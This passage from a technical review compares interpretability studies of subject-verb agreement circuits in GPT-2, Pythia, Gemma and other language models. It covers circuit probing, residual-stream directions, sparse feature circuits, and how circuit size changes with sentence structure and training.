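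His grid contains better material for testing the claim. Affirmative prompts with regular verbs in the present tense come in four versions, with a name or a pronoun and with or without a prefix, and each version has both singular and plural subjects. One could compare "walks" with "walk" in all four, start each search from nothing and require the same performance from every circuit. The prompts would need a clearer context, since the model gets many of them wrong. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* solves this by naming the verb and tense in the prompt before the subject. If circuits for prompts with a prefix still needed many more heads than circuits for prompts without one, the extra words would be a much more plausible cause.

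## What do other methods find in GPT-2 and similar models?

Africa's search considered only attention heads, so it could not show whether heads alone produce agreement. Researchers who used other units have found that an MLP block in the first layer of GPT-2 Small helps determine whether a noun is singular or plural, and that attention in a middle layer moves the subject's number to the last position. In the late layers, the choice of verb depends mostly on one direction in the residual stream.

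### Circuit probing

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, started from a guess about what the model computes on the way to its answer. If GPT-2 works out the subject's number, some group of its neurons should produce similar outputs for all singular subjects and different outputs for plural ones. Circuit probing looks for such a group inside a single attention or MLP block:

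1. Collect prompts such as "the authors behind the assistants" and label each one with the subject's number.
2. Freeze the model's weights and give every neuron in the block a trainable switch.
3. Train the switches so that the block's outputs at the last position point in similar directions for subjects of the same number and in different directions otherwise. A penalty on active neurons keeps the group small.
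4. Set each switch fully on or off. The neurons that stay on form the circuit.
5. Take the circuit's output for one singular and one plural prompt, and label new prompts according to which of the two outputs is closer.
6. Switch off the circuit in the full model and see whether it still chooses the right verb.

Edge Pruning also trains a mask, but it trains the mask to preserve the model's predictions. Circuit probing doesn't use the verb until step 6, which makes that step a fairly independent test. "Neuron" here means a column of any weight matrix in the block, which is broader than its meaning in the earlier sections. Attention blocks therefore have neurons too, and a circuit can include just part of a head.

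Lepori and colleagues first tried circuit probing on small models trained to do arithmetic. One model learned to compute a² − b² (mod 113), which it could also have computed as (a + b)(a − b). The method found circuits for a² and −b² but none for a + b or a − b. Ablating the a² circuit reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 0.8%.

Another of these models computed a² + b, which doesn't require b². A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, still decoded b² with 100% accuracy. Circuit probing's accuracy was only 54.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. But ablating the useless group of neurons that circuit probing returned for b² also ruined the model's performance. Damage from ablation is therefore weak evidence for a circuit unless the circuit also passes step 5.

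### The layer 6 circuit in GPT-2 Small

The prompts for GPT-2 Small had one noun besides the subject, as in "the consultant that the skaters like". Lepori and colleagues counted the model as correct if it gave the right verb, "is" or "are", a higher logit than the wrong one. They also tested the circuits on prompts they had not used to train the switches, which had two extra nouns, as in "the books by the architects next to the executives".

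The circuit in layer 6's attention block had the largest effect. Ablating it made the model substantially worse on both sets of prompts, although the paper graphs the drop without giving exact figures. Ablating five random groups of the same number of neurons from the rest of the block, as a control, did not hurt performance.

The control matters because switching neurons off is close to zero ablation, which can damage a model for reasons unrelated to grammatical number. The model's other predictions also suggest that the damage was fairly specific. After "The surgeons behind the dancer", the intact model ranked "were" and "are" above "was". With the circuit ablated, it ranked "is" and "was" above "were", and "are" fell out of the top 15. Commas, "and" and "who" were still among the likely continuations.

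Most of the circuit lies in heads 0, 3 and 7 of layer 6. The same three heads were the most important for reflexive pronouns, which have to match an earlier noun, as in "the consultants injured themselves". But the circuits for verbs and pronouns share very few neurons, so how much they appear to overlap depends on whether one compares heads or neurons.

The model must work out whether the subject is singular or plural before layer 6 can move that information. Lepori and colleagues separately trained the switches on the second noun in phrases like "the farmer near the parents", so the circuit had to classify "parents" as singular or plural instead of the subject. They found a circuit in the MLP block of layer 0. Ablating it reduced agreement with the *subject* nearly to chance, while ablating random groups of the same size had little effect. This suggests that the block works out whether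 nouns in general are singular or plural. Africa's search could not have found this circuit because it covered only attention heads.

At the last position, the MLP blocks' outputs separate well by the subject's number only from about layer 6 onwards. An MLP block receives input only from its own position, so the number probably becomes available there at around that layer. This is weaker evidence than the ablations, since linear probes can decode the number at the last position in much earlier layers.

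### Why GPT-2 Medium has no such circuit

Lepori and colleagues applied circuit probing to GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, and could not find an agreement circuit in any block. The largest effects were small drops when they ablated circuits in the attention blocks of layers 7 and 18. They suggest that several blocks might compute the subject's number redundantly. The method tests one block at a time, so it would miss a mechanism that survives the loss of any single block. They also warn that circuit probing can show that a model performs a computation but not that it doesn't.

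Schiffman looked for directions in GPT-2 Medium's residual stream instead of individual components, and did find one that controls agreement. The two results are compatible if several blocks write the subject's number along the same direction. Removing one block's contribution would then leave the others in place, while reversing the direction would reverse them all.

### How to extract an algorithmic core

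Schiffman calls a small set of directions an algorithmic core if a model can do the task with only those directions and cannot do it without them. For agreement, the score is

f = (logit of "are" + logit of "were") − (logit of "is" + logit of "was")

so a high value means that the model favours plural verbs. For each prompt, Schiffman records the residual stream at the last position and the gradient of f. A direction belongs in the core if the stream varies along it from prompt to prompt and f responds to that variation.

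Suppose the stream consisted of only three numbers that vary independently, with variances of 100, 0 and 4, and that the gradient of f were (0, 5, 3) on every prompt. The first number varies the most but has no effect on the verb. The second would have a large effect but never changes. To find the core direction, multiply each variance by the matching gradient:

(100 × 0, 0 × 5, 4 × 3) = (0, 0, 12)

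Only the third number is in the core. More generally, if Σ is the covariance matrix of the stream and the gradient g is the same for every prompt, the core direction is Σg.

In a real model, the gradient usually differs between prompts. Schiffman therefore puts the centred activations in a matrix H and the gradients in a matrix J, and computes the singular value decomposition of HJᵀ. This ranks directions by a combination of how much the activations vary along them and how strongly they influence f. In GPT-2 Small, the first direction's squared singular value is 40 times the second's, so Schiffman keeps only the first direction.

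Finding a single direction is less surprising given that the score always compares the same four verbs. If the rest of the network were linear, the method could return at most one direction. Schiffman acknowledges this for GPT-2 Large, whose core comes from the last state, where the map to the logits is linear. In GPT-2 Small, the stream still passes through nonlinear steps, so the gap between the first and second directions is a real finding. The method can return larger cores, as it did for the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, where Schiffman needed 16 directions across two positions, but the answer in that task is a different name in each prompt.

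### Keeping, removing and flipping the core

The main test used prompts like "The key to the cabinets", in which the second noun always differed in number from the subject. Schiffman built 1,200 of them from five templates, some with opening words such as "In this ancient kingdom" and some deliberately ungrammatical. Half of the prompts began with "In the past,". Schiffman used one half of the set to extract the core and the other half to test it.

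Let z be the stream's position along the core direction, measured from its average. Schiffman then made three changes:

- keeping only the core, which leaves z alone and sets everything else in the stream to its average;
- removing the core, which sets z to 0;
- flipping the core, which replaces z with −z, so +3 becomes −3.

The table reports AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen plural prompt gets a higher f than a randomly chosen singular one. A perfect model scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a model that always reverses the rule scores 0.

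| Model | Layer of the core | Unchanged | Core only | Core removed | Core flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 12 | 0.911 | 0.994 | 0.241 | 0.038 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 22 of 24 | 0.934 | 0.997 | 0.217 | 0.023 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.921 | 0.975 | 0.244 | 0.021 |
| LLaMA-3.1 (8B) | 28 of 32 | 0.808 | 0.918 | 0.209 | 0.092 |
| Gemma-2 (9B) | 42 of 42 | 0.886 | 0.978 | 0.102 | 0.035 |
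| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 62 of 64 | 0.890 | 0.949 | 0.213 | 0.076 |

AUC avoids a problem with Africa's base prompts. A component that favours the singular verb after every subject lowers f equally on singular and plural prompts, so it can't improve the AUC.

Every model did better with only the core than with its whole residual stream, and without the core it did worse than guessing. The attractors probably explain both results. If the rest of the stream carries some information about "cabinets", removing the rest helps the model, and keeping only the rest leads it to the wrong verb.

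The subject and the attractor always have opposite grammatical numbers in these prompts, so a direction that encoded the attractor's number would separate the prompts just as well as one that encoded the subject's. Schiffman therefore repeated the tests on prompts where the two numbers vary independently. The core still passed, but two obvious alternatives failed: the direction of greatest variance and the direction that the model's output weights associate with the plural verbs.

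Flipping the core also works when a model writes freely. Given "We hold these truths to be self-evident" from the Declaration of Independence, GPT-2 Medium continued with "that all men is created equal, that they is endowed". LLaMA-3.1 made mistakes with "has" and "have", which are not among the four verbs in f, so the direction seems to represent grammatical number beyond those four verbs.

These findings don't show how many components GPT-2 Small uses for agreement, since one head or a hundred could write to the same direction. But the same direction worked in prompts with and without opening words, so if prompts with opening words need more heads, the extra heads probably help determine whether the subject is singular or plural rather than add a separate way of choosing the verb.

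### Circuits with one main head

In some other models, a single attention head carries most of the information about the subject's number. In *Learning to Agree*, a 2023 work-in-progress poster, Hanna used ACDC to find a circuit in Pythia-160m, which is about the same size as GPT-2 Small. For "The customers the chef likes", which should continue with a plural verb such as "come", the circuit contains two attention heads and five MLP blocks. Head L6H4 sends the subject's number to the MLP blocks in layers 8 to 10 and also affects the logits directly.

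Hanna examined the head with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate vector into logits as if it were the model's final state. The head's output favoured "are" and "were", as well as the French "sont" and the Dutch "hebben", which are also plural verb forms. The poster gives no faithfulness score for the circuit, so it is hard to know how much of the mechanism it misses. Still, two heads is very few for a sentence with an attractor in the middle.

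Ferrando and Costa-jussà traced the signal from L13H7 in Gemma 2B more closely, using prompts such as "The executive that embarrassed the manager" paired with versions that had a plural subject. The largest source of variation in the head's output separates singular from plural subjects. They also calculated the dot product between that output and the input weights of the main verb neuron, which measures how strongly the head pushes the neuron up or down. The dot product was negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones. These signs fit the proposed mechanism, because the neuron favours singular verbs when its value is negative.

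The same components appeared in Spanish. L13H7 again had a large effect and L17H4 a smaller one, while L17H7 worked against the correct verb in both languages. However, the MLP block in layer 17 contributed more in Spanish. One neuron in that block responds only to plural subjects and promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà then took the number direction from 50 English examples and added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects, which made the model switch to plural verbs. Subtracting it on sentences with plural subjects had the opposite effect, and the most likely words other than verbs mostly stayed the same. This is good evidence that the head's signal affects the verb, but it doesn't show that one head is enough, because they did not test the head and neurons with the rest of the model ablated.

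Yao and colleagues describe a circuit of the same general form in pythia-1b, with one head and 18 neurons. The three models differ in size and training, so using a few heads to pass the subject's number to later MLP neurons may be a common solution.

### Twenty-nine languages

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (August 2026) covers more languages but gives less detail about each mechanism. It tests six models from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on 29 languages. Of these languages, 24 change the verb for all the kinds of subject tested, English changes it only in the third-person singular, and four (Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish) don't change it to match the subject. The prompts resemble entries in a grammar book, for example "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he".

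For each language, the researchers used activation patching on 50 prompts to score every head by how much it restores the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one. They then correlated the scores for two languages in the same model, ignoring whether each head helped or hurt.

The average correlation between languages that conjugate their verbs was 0.59, from 11,622 comparisons. The standard deviation was 0.32, so some pairs of languages had much more in common than others. The average was highest, at 0.69, when patching changed "I" to "you", and lowest, at 0.50, when it changed "they" to "we". For "he" and "they", the contrast closest to Africa's task, it was 0.56 in one direction and 0.54 in the other.

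English is the most informative case for the GPT-2 results. To include languages without conjugation, the researchers used a second score, which measures only how much patching raises the logit of the correct form. On this score, the English maps looked more like those of conjugating languages when the verb needed an "-s" than when it didn't. This was true in all six models, though the difference was small in two. The prompts had the same format in both cases, so which heads are important seems to depend on whether the verb has to change with the subject. This is another reason to separate Africa's negated and past-tense prompts, where the verb rarely changes, from the others.

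The most important heads gave 29% of their attention to the pronoun in conjugating languages, compared with 18% in the other four. A head that ranked in the top 20 for two conjugating languages usually divided its attention similarly in both.

These maps do not show how large the circuit is. Twenty is the number of heads the researchers chose to examine, and they never tested those heads on their own. Like Africa, they left out the MLP blocks. They also note that results from conjugation drills may not apply to ordinary sentences.

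### How the 12 heads compare

| Work | Model | Unit | Main finding | Comparison with Africa's 12 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lepori and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | neurons within one block | layer 6 attention (mainly heads 0, 3 and 7) and the MLP block of layer 0 | L6H0 is in both |
| Timkey and Linzen | GPT-2 Small | heads | four heads that attend from verbs to subjects | L6H0 is in both |
| Schiffman | GPT-2 Small and five others | directions in the stream | one direction | does not identify heads |
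| Hanna | Pythia-160m | heads and MLP blocks | two heads, five blocks | different model |
| Ferrando and Costa-jussà | Gemma 2B | heads and neurons | one main head and a few neurons | different model |
| *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* | six models, none of them GPT-2 | heads | similar heads across languages | different models |

Each model's heads develop separately during training, so L6H4 in Pythia-160m has no special connection to L6H4 in GPT-2 Small. Depth is easier to compare. In both models, information about the subject's grammatical number reaches the last position at around layer 6 of 12, but with only two models this could easily be a coincidence.

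L6H0 is the only one of Africa's 12 heads that is also named in the other work on GPT-2 Small, and the only head he found between layers 3 and 8. A head picked at random from layer 6 would have a 25% chance of being one of the three that Lepori and colleagues identified, so the match alone is weak evidence. The separate finding that L6H0 attends from verbs to subjects makes the match more convincing.

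Africa classed L6H0 as invariant, but that result may reflect his prompts more than the head. When the whole prompt is "Alice", a head that brings the subject's number to the last position has almost nothing else to attend to.

The late heads are harder to reconcile with the other results. In Africa's experiments, three of the four heads with the largest effects were in layer 11. Schiffman's results suggest that these heads aren't the main carriers of number in sentences with an attractor. Schiffman appears to count completed layers, since the final state of the 36-layer GPT-2 Large is numbered 36. If so, the core of GPT-2 Small comes just before the heads of layer 11 (counting from 0) run.

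Those heads can still read the subject's position, which the flip leaves unchanged. If they carried a strong number signal from there, they should have restored much of the correct preference, but the AUC fell to 0.038. They could still strengthen a preference already present at the last position, which would help with a prompt like "Alice", where number information doesn't need to move between positions.

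None of these studies replicates the 12 heads. The ones that use GPT-2 Small have different prompts and units, and none runs Africa's circuit. A fairly simple check would be to change the subject from singular to plural and measure how far each head's output moves along Schiffman's core direction. This would cover the heads in the first 11 layers, and direct logit attribution could cover the last layer, layer 11. If the 12 heads are the main agreement heads, they should account for most of the change. If the change is spread over many other heads, or comes mainly from MLP blocks, the base circuit is probably specific to Africa's prompts.

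## Does the circuit grow when other words separate the subject from the verb?

None of the settings in Africa's study puts a phrase between the subject and its verb, although linguists grade the difficulty of agreement mainly by what comes between them. "The keys are" is easiest. "The keys to the door are" is harder because a prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb and "door" is an attractor. A relative clause, which describes a noun and has its own verb, is usually harder still. In "the keys that the guard holds are", "holds" agrees with "guard", and "are" then has to agree with "keys".

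This scale predicts mistakes. In 2016, Linzen and colleagues counted attraction errors, in which a network picks the verb form that matches the attractor. Their LSTM made these errors 9.9% of the time in sentences with a relative clause that opened with a word such as "that", and 3.2% of the time in sentences with no relative clause. Attractors still cause errors in transformers. On sentences with a prepositional phrase, pythia-1b gets both the singular and the plural version right 94.8% of the time, and Yao and colleagues found that its errors involve a second noun whose number differs from the subject's.

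If circuits grow with linguistic complexity, they should get bigger along this scale.

### Two mechanisms in GPT-2

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) studies how GPT-2's neurons behave on different sentence structures. It applies activation patching to one neuron at a time, using sentences that differ in the subject's number, and calls the result the neuron's indirect effect.

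They found that GPT-2 used one mechanism when the subject stood directly before its verb and another when other words separated them. It used the second mechanism whether the separating words were a prepositional phrase or a relative clause, although these sentences differ in difficulty. It used the first for "The athlete that the managers like", which contains a relative clause but has "managers" directly before "like".

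This is evidence that the circuit changes when a first word comes between the subject and the verb, not that it grows steadily. It doesn't show whether the circuit's size changes, because two sets of neurons can be equally large without sharing any neurons.

### Circuits made of learned features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, compared similar structures using a different unit. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they used learned features instead. A feature is a direction in a component's output that a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, discovers in training. The autoencoder has to rebuild each output x from a few features out of a very large stock:

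x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a feature's direction, and each f is how active that feature is, which is zero for almost all features. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε is the part of the input that the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct. One feature might be active on plural nouns, and another on words that open a relative clause. In a feature circuit, each feature at each token position is a node, and so is each ε.

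Marks and colleagues tested four structures in Pythia-70m, which has only six layers, and in Gemma-2-2B.

| Structure | Example prompt | Verb forms compared |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is, are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes, like |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has, have |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does, do |

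They estimated every node's indirect effect with integrated gradients and kept the nodes above a threshold, so a lower threshold gives a larger circuit. To score a circuit C, they set all the other nodes to their average values and calculated

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is the difference in log probability between the two verb forms, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. A faithfulness of 0.5 means the circuit reproduces half of the increase in m that the full model gets from using the sentence's own node values instead of the averages.

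On average across the four structures, about 100 nodes explained more than half of the performance in Pythia-70m, and about 500 did in Gemma-2-2B. When the nodes were neurons, explaining half took about 1,500 in Pythia-70m and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors features, because a single leftover node can hold a lot of information that no feature describes.

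Averages across sentence structures can't show whether harder structures need more nodes. The most detailed results are for agreement across a relative clause, where the annotated circuits have 86 nodes in Pythia-70m and 223 in Gemma-2-2B, each with a faithfulness of 0.21. The 86 nodes therefore gave about a fifth of the performance on relative clauses, while about 100 nodes gave more than half on average, so the circuit seems to grow.

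The two figures aren't quite comparable, though, because the 86 nodes include the model's embeddings and earliest layers, while the averages come from tests that excluded the first third of each circuit. The tests excluded early nodes because those respond to specific nouns, and the test prompts used new nouns. Faithfulness can also rise quickly as a circuit gets larger. I would treat this as only a weak hint that relative clauses need more features than the average structure.

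The diagrams show two pathways for relative clauses in both models. In one, features that respond to the subject's number directly promote the matching verb forms. In the other, features that respond to phrase and clause boundaries help move the number to the end of the relative clause. Gemma-2-2B also has features that activate at a noun of a particular number and stay active until the end of the whole noun phrase. Much of the relative-clause circuit reappears in the circuit for prepositional phrases, and less of it in the circuits for the other two structures, which is the same division as in GPT-2's neurons.

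### Zero, one or two hops

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) traced the routes in Pythia-70m in more detail. They trained their own autoencoders and used pairs of sentences that differ only in the subject's number. To test a feature, they replaced its value in one sentence with its value in the other. They measured the model's preference over 367 pairs of verb forms and counted the feature as important if the replacement moved that preference more than 20% of the way to the model's preference on the other sentence.

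They describe each route by its number of hops. In one hop, attention moves information from one token position to another.

The 0-hop route handles prompts like "The man that the dog", where the next verb agrees with "dog". The subject is already at the last position, so features that mark it as plural can act on the features that determine the verb's form without using attention. Some of the verb features in layer 4's MLP block are specific to this case.

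The 1-hop route carries the subject's number directly to the last position. In "The dogs that the woman sees", the first MLP block marks "dogs" as plural, and attention later activates a feature at "sees" that promotes plural verbs. One attention head accounts for 56% of the link between the most prominent plural-noun feature and the most prominent plural-verb feature.

The 2-hop route goes through the token right after the subject, which is "that" in the last example and "in" in "The men in the park". At that token, a layer 2 feature that is more active after a singular subject inhibits a plural-verb feature in layer 4, and another layer 2 feature that is more active after a plural subject promotes it. A plural subject therefore promotes the plural verb partly by suppressing the feature that would have inhibited it.

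The table shows the routes for three kinds of sentence and the number of important features in the noun's embedding. The embedding is the vector the model looks up for the word before any layer runs.

| Between subject and verb | Example | Routes in Pythia-70m | Embedding features: Pythia-70m | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The man that the dog | 0-hop | 7 | 2 | 3 |
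| Prepositional phrase | The man in the park | 1-hop and 2-hop | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Relative clause | The man that the dog sees | 1-hop and 2-hop | 8 | 3 | 2 |

The feature counts hardly change and follow no consistent order. This is expected, since later words should not make it harder to record that "men" is plural.

The circuit grows modestly. When other words separate the subject from the verb, Pythia-70m needs attention to move the subject's number to the last token, and it uses two routes that it can do without when the subject comes last. But it uses the same two routes for a relative clause as for a prepositional phrase. Solinsky and Pakhomov also tested longer sentences, such as "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for", and found no route with three or more hops. All the important features were at the subject, the token after it or the last token.

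Solinsky and Pakhomov's best evidence for growth also comes from the longer sentences. They found an enormous number of important features, and the circuit was too complex to show in a figure. But they give no count, and they suspect that their autoencoders often split one feature into several near-copies. The 20% test could also inflate the number, because it divides by the difference between the model's preferences on the two sentences. If that difference is small on long sentences, even a slight change can make a feature count as important.

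A feature can also influence the model's choice of verb without helping it choose correctly. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister", and the 0-hop route is enough. But the model copies the plural signal from "lawyers" onto every token of the relative clause, including "minister", where it pushes towards a plural verb. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed this feature from the last token, the preference for a singular verb increased. More components can therefore affect the verb in a difficult sentence even if the model doesn't need them to get it right.

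### One circuit on several kinds of sentence

Yao and colleagues instead asked whether a circuit found in pythia-1b on one kind of sentence also works on others. The circuit is the one with 18 neurons and one head that they built from prompts such as "The guard near the doctors". The head is L13H7, and the main agreement head in Gemma 2B has the same label by coincidence.

They scored it with two measures. Let b be the start of a sentence, such as "The key to the cabinet", and let s be the same words with the subject's number switched, "The keys to the cabinet". To get the agreement gap G, they subtracted the logit of the verb that suits s from the logit of the verb that suits b and averaged the differences, so G should be positive on b and negative on s.

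Necessity measures how much of the gap disappears when the circuit's activations are replaced by their averages:

necessity = [G(b) − G(b with the circuit averaged)] / G(b)

Sufficiency measures how far the model moves towards the other verb when the circuit gets its activations from s:

sufficiency = [G(b) − G(b with the circuit taken from s)] / [G(b) − G(s)]

On sentences with a prepositional phrase, G is +3.48 on b and −3.48 on s. Replacing the circuit's activations on b with their averages reduces G to +0.76, so necessity is 2.72 / 3.48 = 78%. Replacing them with the activations from s changes G to −2.29, so sufficiency is 5.77 / 6.96 = 83%.

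| Sentence type | Example | Gap on b | Necessity | Sufficiency | Gap left after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing between | The guard | 6.49 | 67% | 78% | 2.1 |
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 3.48 | 78% | 83% | 0.8 |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 4.48 | 86% | 89% | 0.6 |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 4.30 | 76% | 80% | 1.0 |
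| WikiText | The origins of Imagism | 4.29 | 73% | 82% | 1.2 |

The last column is calculated from the gap and the necessity. Yao and colleagues took 80 sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

This circuit explains about as much of the model's behaviour on relative clauses as on prepositional phrases, or slightly more. If relative clauses required many extra components to carry the number, it should explain less. It leaves the most unexplained on the simplest sentences, where other components keep a gap of about 2.1. The growth claim predicts the opposite, but the simple sentences are structurally unusual because the subject is the last token, so the number can reach the verb prediction without L13H7.

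The relative clauses in this test are also easier than they could be. Their second noun is always singular, so it is an attractor only when the subject is plural. The model's gap is also larger on these clauses than on prepositional phrases.

Simple sentences also differed from the others in another test. Yao and colleagues took the circuit's activations from one kind of sentence and put them into another kind whose subject had the opposite number. In sentences with a prepositional phrase, activations from relative-clause sentences had a sufficiency of 95% to 97%, but those from simple sentences reached only 59%. The signal seems to have much the same form whenever other words separate the subject from the verb.

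### Distance matters less than the last word

Further tests changed the prepositional-phrase sentences in small ways. Sufficiency was 83% on the originals.

| Change | Example | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| One-word opening | Apparently, the guard near the doctors | 81% |
| Opening phrase for a place | At the office, the guard near the doctors | 85% |
| Adjective on the subject | The tall guard near the doctors | 83% |
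| Adjective on the second noun | The guard near the tall doctors | 86% |
| Two adjectives on the second noun | The guard near the respected senior doctors | 88% |
| Adverb at the end | The guard near the doctors often | 42% |

Two extra adjectives put more distance between subject and verb without reducing the circuit's sufficiency, but one adverb cut sufficiency by half. The model itself had no trouble with the adverb sentences. Its gap before the swap was 3.70, slightly larger than without the adverb. After the swap the gap was still +0.56, so components outside the circuit kept the original verb ahead.

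Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons that determine the verb's form may be specific to predictions right after a noun phrase. If so, pythia-1b uses different neurons for this last step after "often" than after "doctors". A circuit covering both cases would need both groups of neurons, and would be larger because the prompts are more varied.

Africa's circuit for prompts with a prefix had 82 heads. In pythia-1b, however, the same 18 neurons and one head work almost equally well with and without an opening. Yao and colleagues deliberately avoided openings such as "Yesterday", which influence the tense of the verb. They tested a different model and checked whether the same circuit still worked, without searching for a new one, but their result makes it less likely that opening words alone require a much larger agreement circuit.

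### Choices behind the 18 neurons

The count of 18 neurons depends on choices that Yao and colleagues made by hand. They built the circuit around head L13H7 because they found that it carries most of the signal in the fully trained model, though other heads do so earlier in training. They chose 21 candidate neurons, partly from RelP scores and partly from an earlier search for neurons that write along the direction encoding grammatical number. They then removed three neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal mattered least. They state that the resulting circuit is not guaranteed to be the smallest or the best.

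They also restricted the circuit to neurons in layers 1 to 12 at the subject, the head, and neurons in layers 14 and 15 at the last position. Averaging everything in this area gives a necessity of 83%, compared with 78% for the circuit, and swapping everything gives a sufficiency of 88%, compared with 83%. The area contains 114,688 neurons, but the circuit's 18 capture nearly all of the area's effect.

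The first MLP block is outside the area because averaging it at the subject's position badly damaged the model's predictions. Yao and colleagues think this block may compute the subject's number, which would match the finding from circuit probing in GPT-2 Small. The 18 neurons and the head would then only strengthen, move and use an existing signal.

Five of the eight neurons at the last position work against the correct verb. Averaging all five increases the gap by about 25%. Yao and colleagues kept them to describe the mechanism, but someone looking for the smallest circuit that performs well would have no reason to include them.

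To find the one-dimensional channel in L13H7, they trained a direction so that swapping the head's output along only that direction would change the verb. On prepositional-phrase sentences, the whole head has a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%. The single direction scores 71% on both, while the other 255 dimensions score −5% and −3%, respectively. The direction scores slightly higher than the whole head because the rest of the head's output works weakly against agreement.

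### What else could a relative clause recruit?

The high scores on relative clauses show that the 18 neurons and the head do similar work there, but the model may also use other components. Both measures, like activation patching in general, can miss components that behave the same way for singular and plural subjects.

A component that marks where the relative clause ends in "The guard that the doctor liked" could be one of these. Averaging its output over sentences from the same template would also change little. But L13H7 has to take the number from "guard" rather than "doctor", and other components must supply the information that directs its attention. A harder sentence might well need more of these components, and tests of necessity and sufficiency would not reveal them.

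The circuits that Marks and colleagues found do include features for phrase boundaries, but their method, too, can only find features whose activity changes with the subject's number.

Solinsky and Pakhomov tried to find the missing information directly. They took an important head in Pythia-70m and removed features one at a time from its query, the vector that helps determine where the head attends. In 11.0% of cases, this weakened the link between subject and verb by more than half. Removing random directions did the same in 11.6% of cases, so they abandoned this part of the analysis.

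The neurons at the preposition, which Yao and colleagues left out of their circuit, are a clearer case of growth. L13H7 takes the number from the preposition as well as from the subject, much as in the 2-hop route of Pythia-70m, but the preposition has about half the effect. A sentence with nothing between subject and verb has no preposition, so the model uses something extra here that the count of 18 neurons and one head leaves out.

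Sufficiency is in one respect a weaker test than faithfulness, because the rest of the model keeps working normally during the swap. Yao and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing the other neurons in their chosen area with values from random sentences, but they left all the other attention heads intact. The gap stayed between 3.5 and 3.7, so the replaced neurons hardly matter on prepositional-phrase sentences.

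### A ranking for GPT-2 Small

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, ranked GPT-2 Small's components without corrupted prompts. They calculated gradients on 100 examples of a task, each in five paraphrases, and gave high scores to components that contribute heavily to the directions the gradients share. Because this method does not rely on pairs of prompts that differ only in grammatical number, it could in principle find components that the tests above miss.

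They ranked the 144 heads and two weight matrices from each MLP block, 168 units in all. Three of the twelve tasks were versions of agreement, which they treated as one family. Two units were specialised for agreement, and three others had a broader role in it. When they restricted the residual stream to the directions associated with these five units, the logit difference rose by 1.05 to 1.73 on the agreement tasks. It also rose by 1.92 on a gender bias task, so the five units are not exclusive to agreement.

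Five units passed a set of cut-offs for belonging to agreement more than to other families of tasks, but five is not the size of the agreement circuit. Another nine heads helped on all twelve tasks, and raised the logit difference on agreement by at least as much as the five did. The size of a circuit taken from the ranking depends on how many of the top units are kept. The sets of two, three and five also cover the agreement tasks together, so they can't be used to compare simple sentences with relative clauses.

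The nine general heads are all in layers 0 to 2. They include L2H1, which is in Africa's base circuit, and L2H9, which attends from verbs to subjects in Timkey and Linzen's study. Zhang and colleagues found no heads specialised for any task or family in layers 3 to 6, although in circuit probing, the most important attention block for agreement was in layer 6. Both results can be right, because the same three heads in layer 6 also matter for reflexive pronouns, and a head with several uses could easily fail a test for specialisation.

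## What else changes a circuit's size, and how can sizes be compared fairly?

A circuit's size can change even when the task and the sentences stay the same. In the Pythia models, the number of neurons that researchers count for agreement varies with training length and random seed, sometimes by a factor of ten. The size also depends on the search method and its settings. Anyone who attributes a larger circuit to a harder sentence therefore has to know how much these other factors contribute.

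### The circuit shrinks after the model has learned the rule

Yao and colleagues tracked subject-verb agreement during the training of pythia-1b and ten copies of pythia-410m with different random seeds. All the models learned the rule early. By step 2,000 of 143,000, pythia-1b got both the singular and the plural version of a sentence right 99.0% of the time, and the median for the ten smaller models was 96.9%. By the end of training, these figures had fallen to 94.8% and 91.7%.

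At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), they measured the number of neurons involved at the subject's position:

1. Score every MLP neuron at that position with RelP.
2. Rank the neurons, starting with the one that most supports the correct verb.
3. Take the top k neurons and measure their joint necessity and sufficiency.
4. Find the smallest k for which both are at least 50%.

They call this number k50. They tested only powers of two and interpolated between them, so a value such as 21 is an estimate. The table shows k50 for pythia-1b, alongside the number of heads that score at least 10% individually. A head's score is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency.

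| Training step | k50 | Heads scoring at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 83 | 3 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 3 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 3 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 2 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 2 |

The number of neurons fell by a factor of 18, while the number of heads hardly changed. Someone who counted only heads, as Africa did, would have missed the shrinkage but noticed that different heads took over. L15H7 had the highest score at steps 2,000 to 8,000, and L13H7 had it from step 18,000 onwards.

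The neurons changed less. All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were already in the set of 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set. Pythia-1b seems to have come to rely on fewer of the neurons it was already using.

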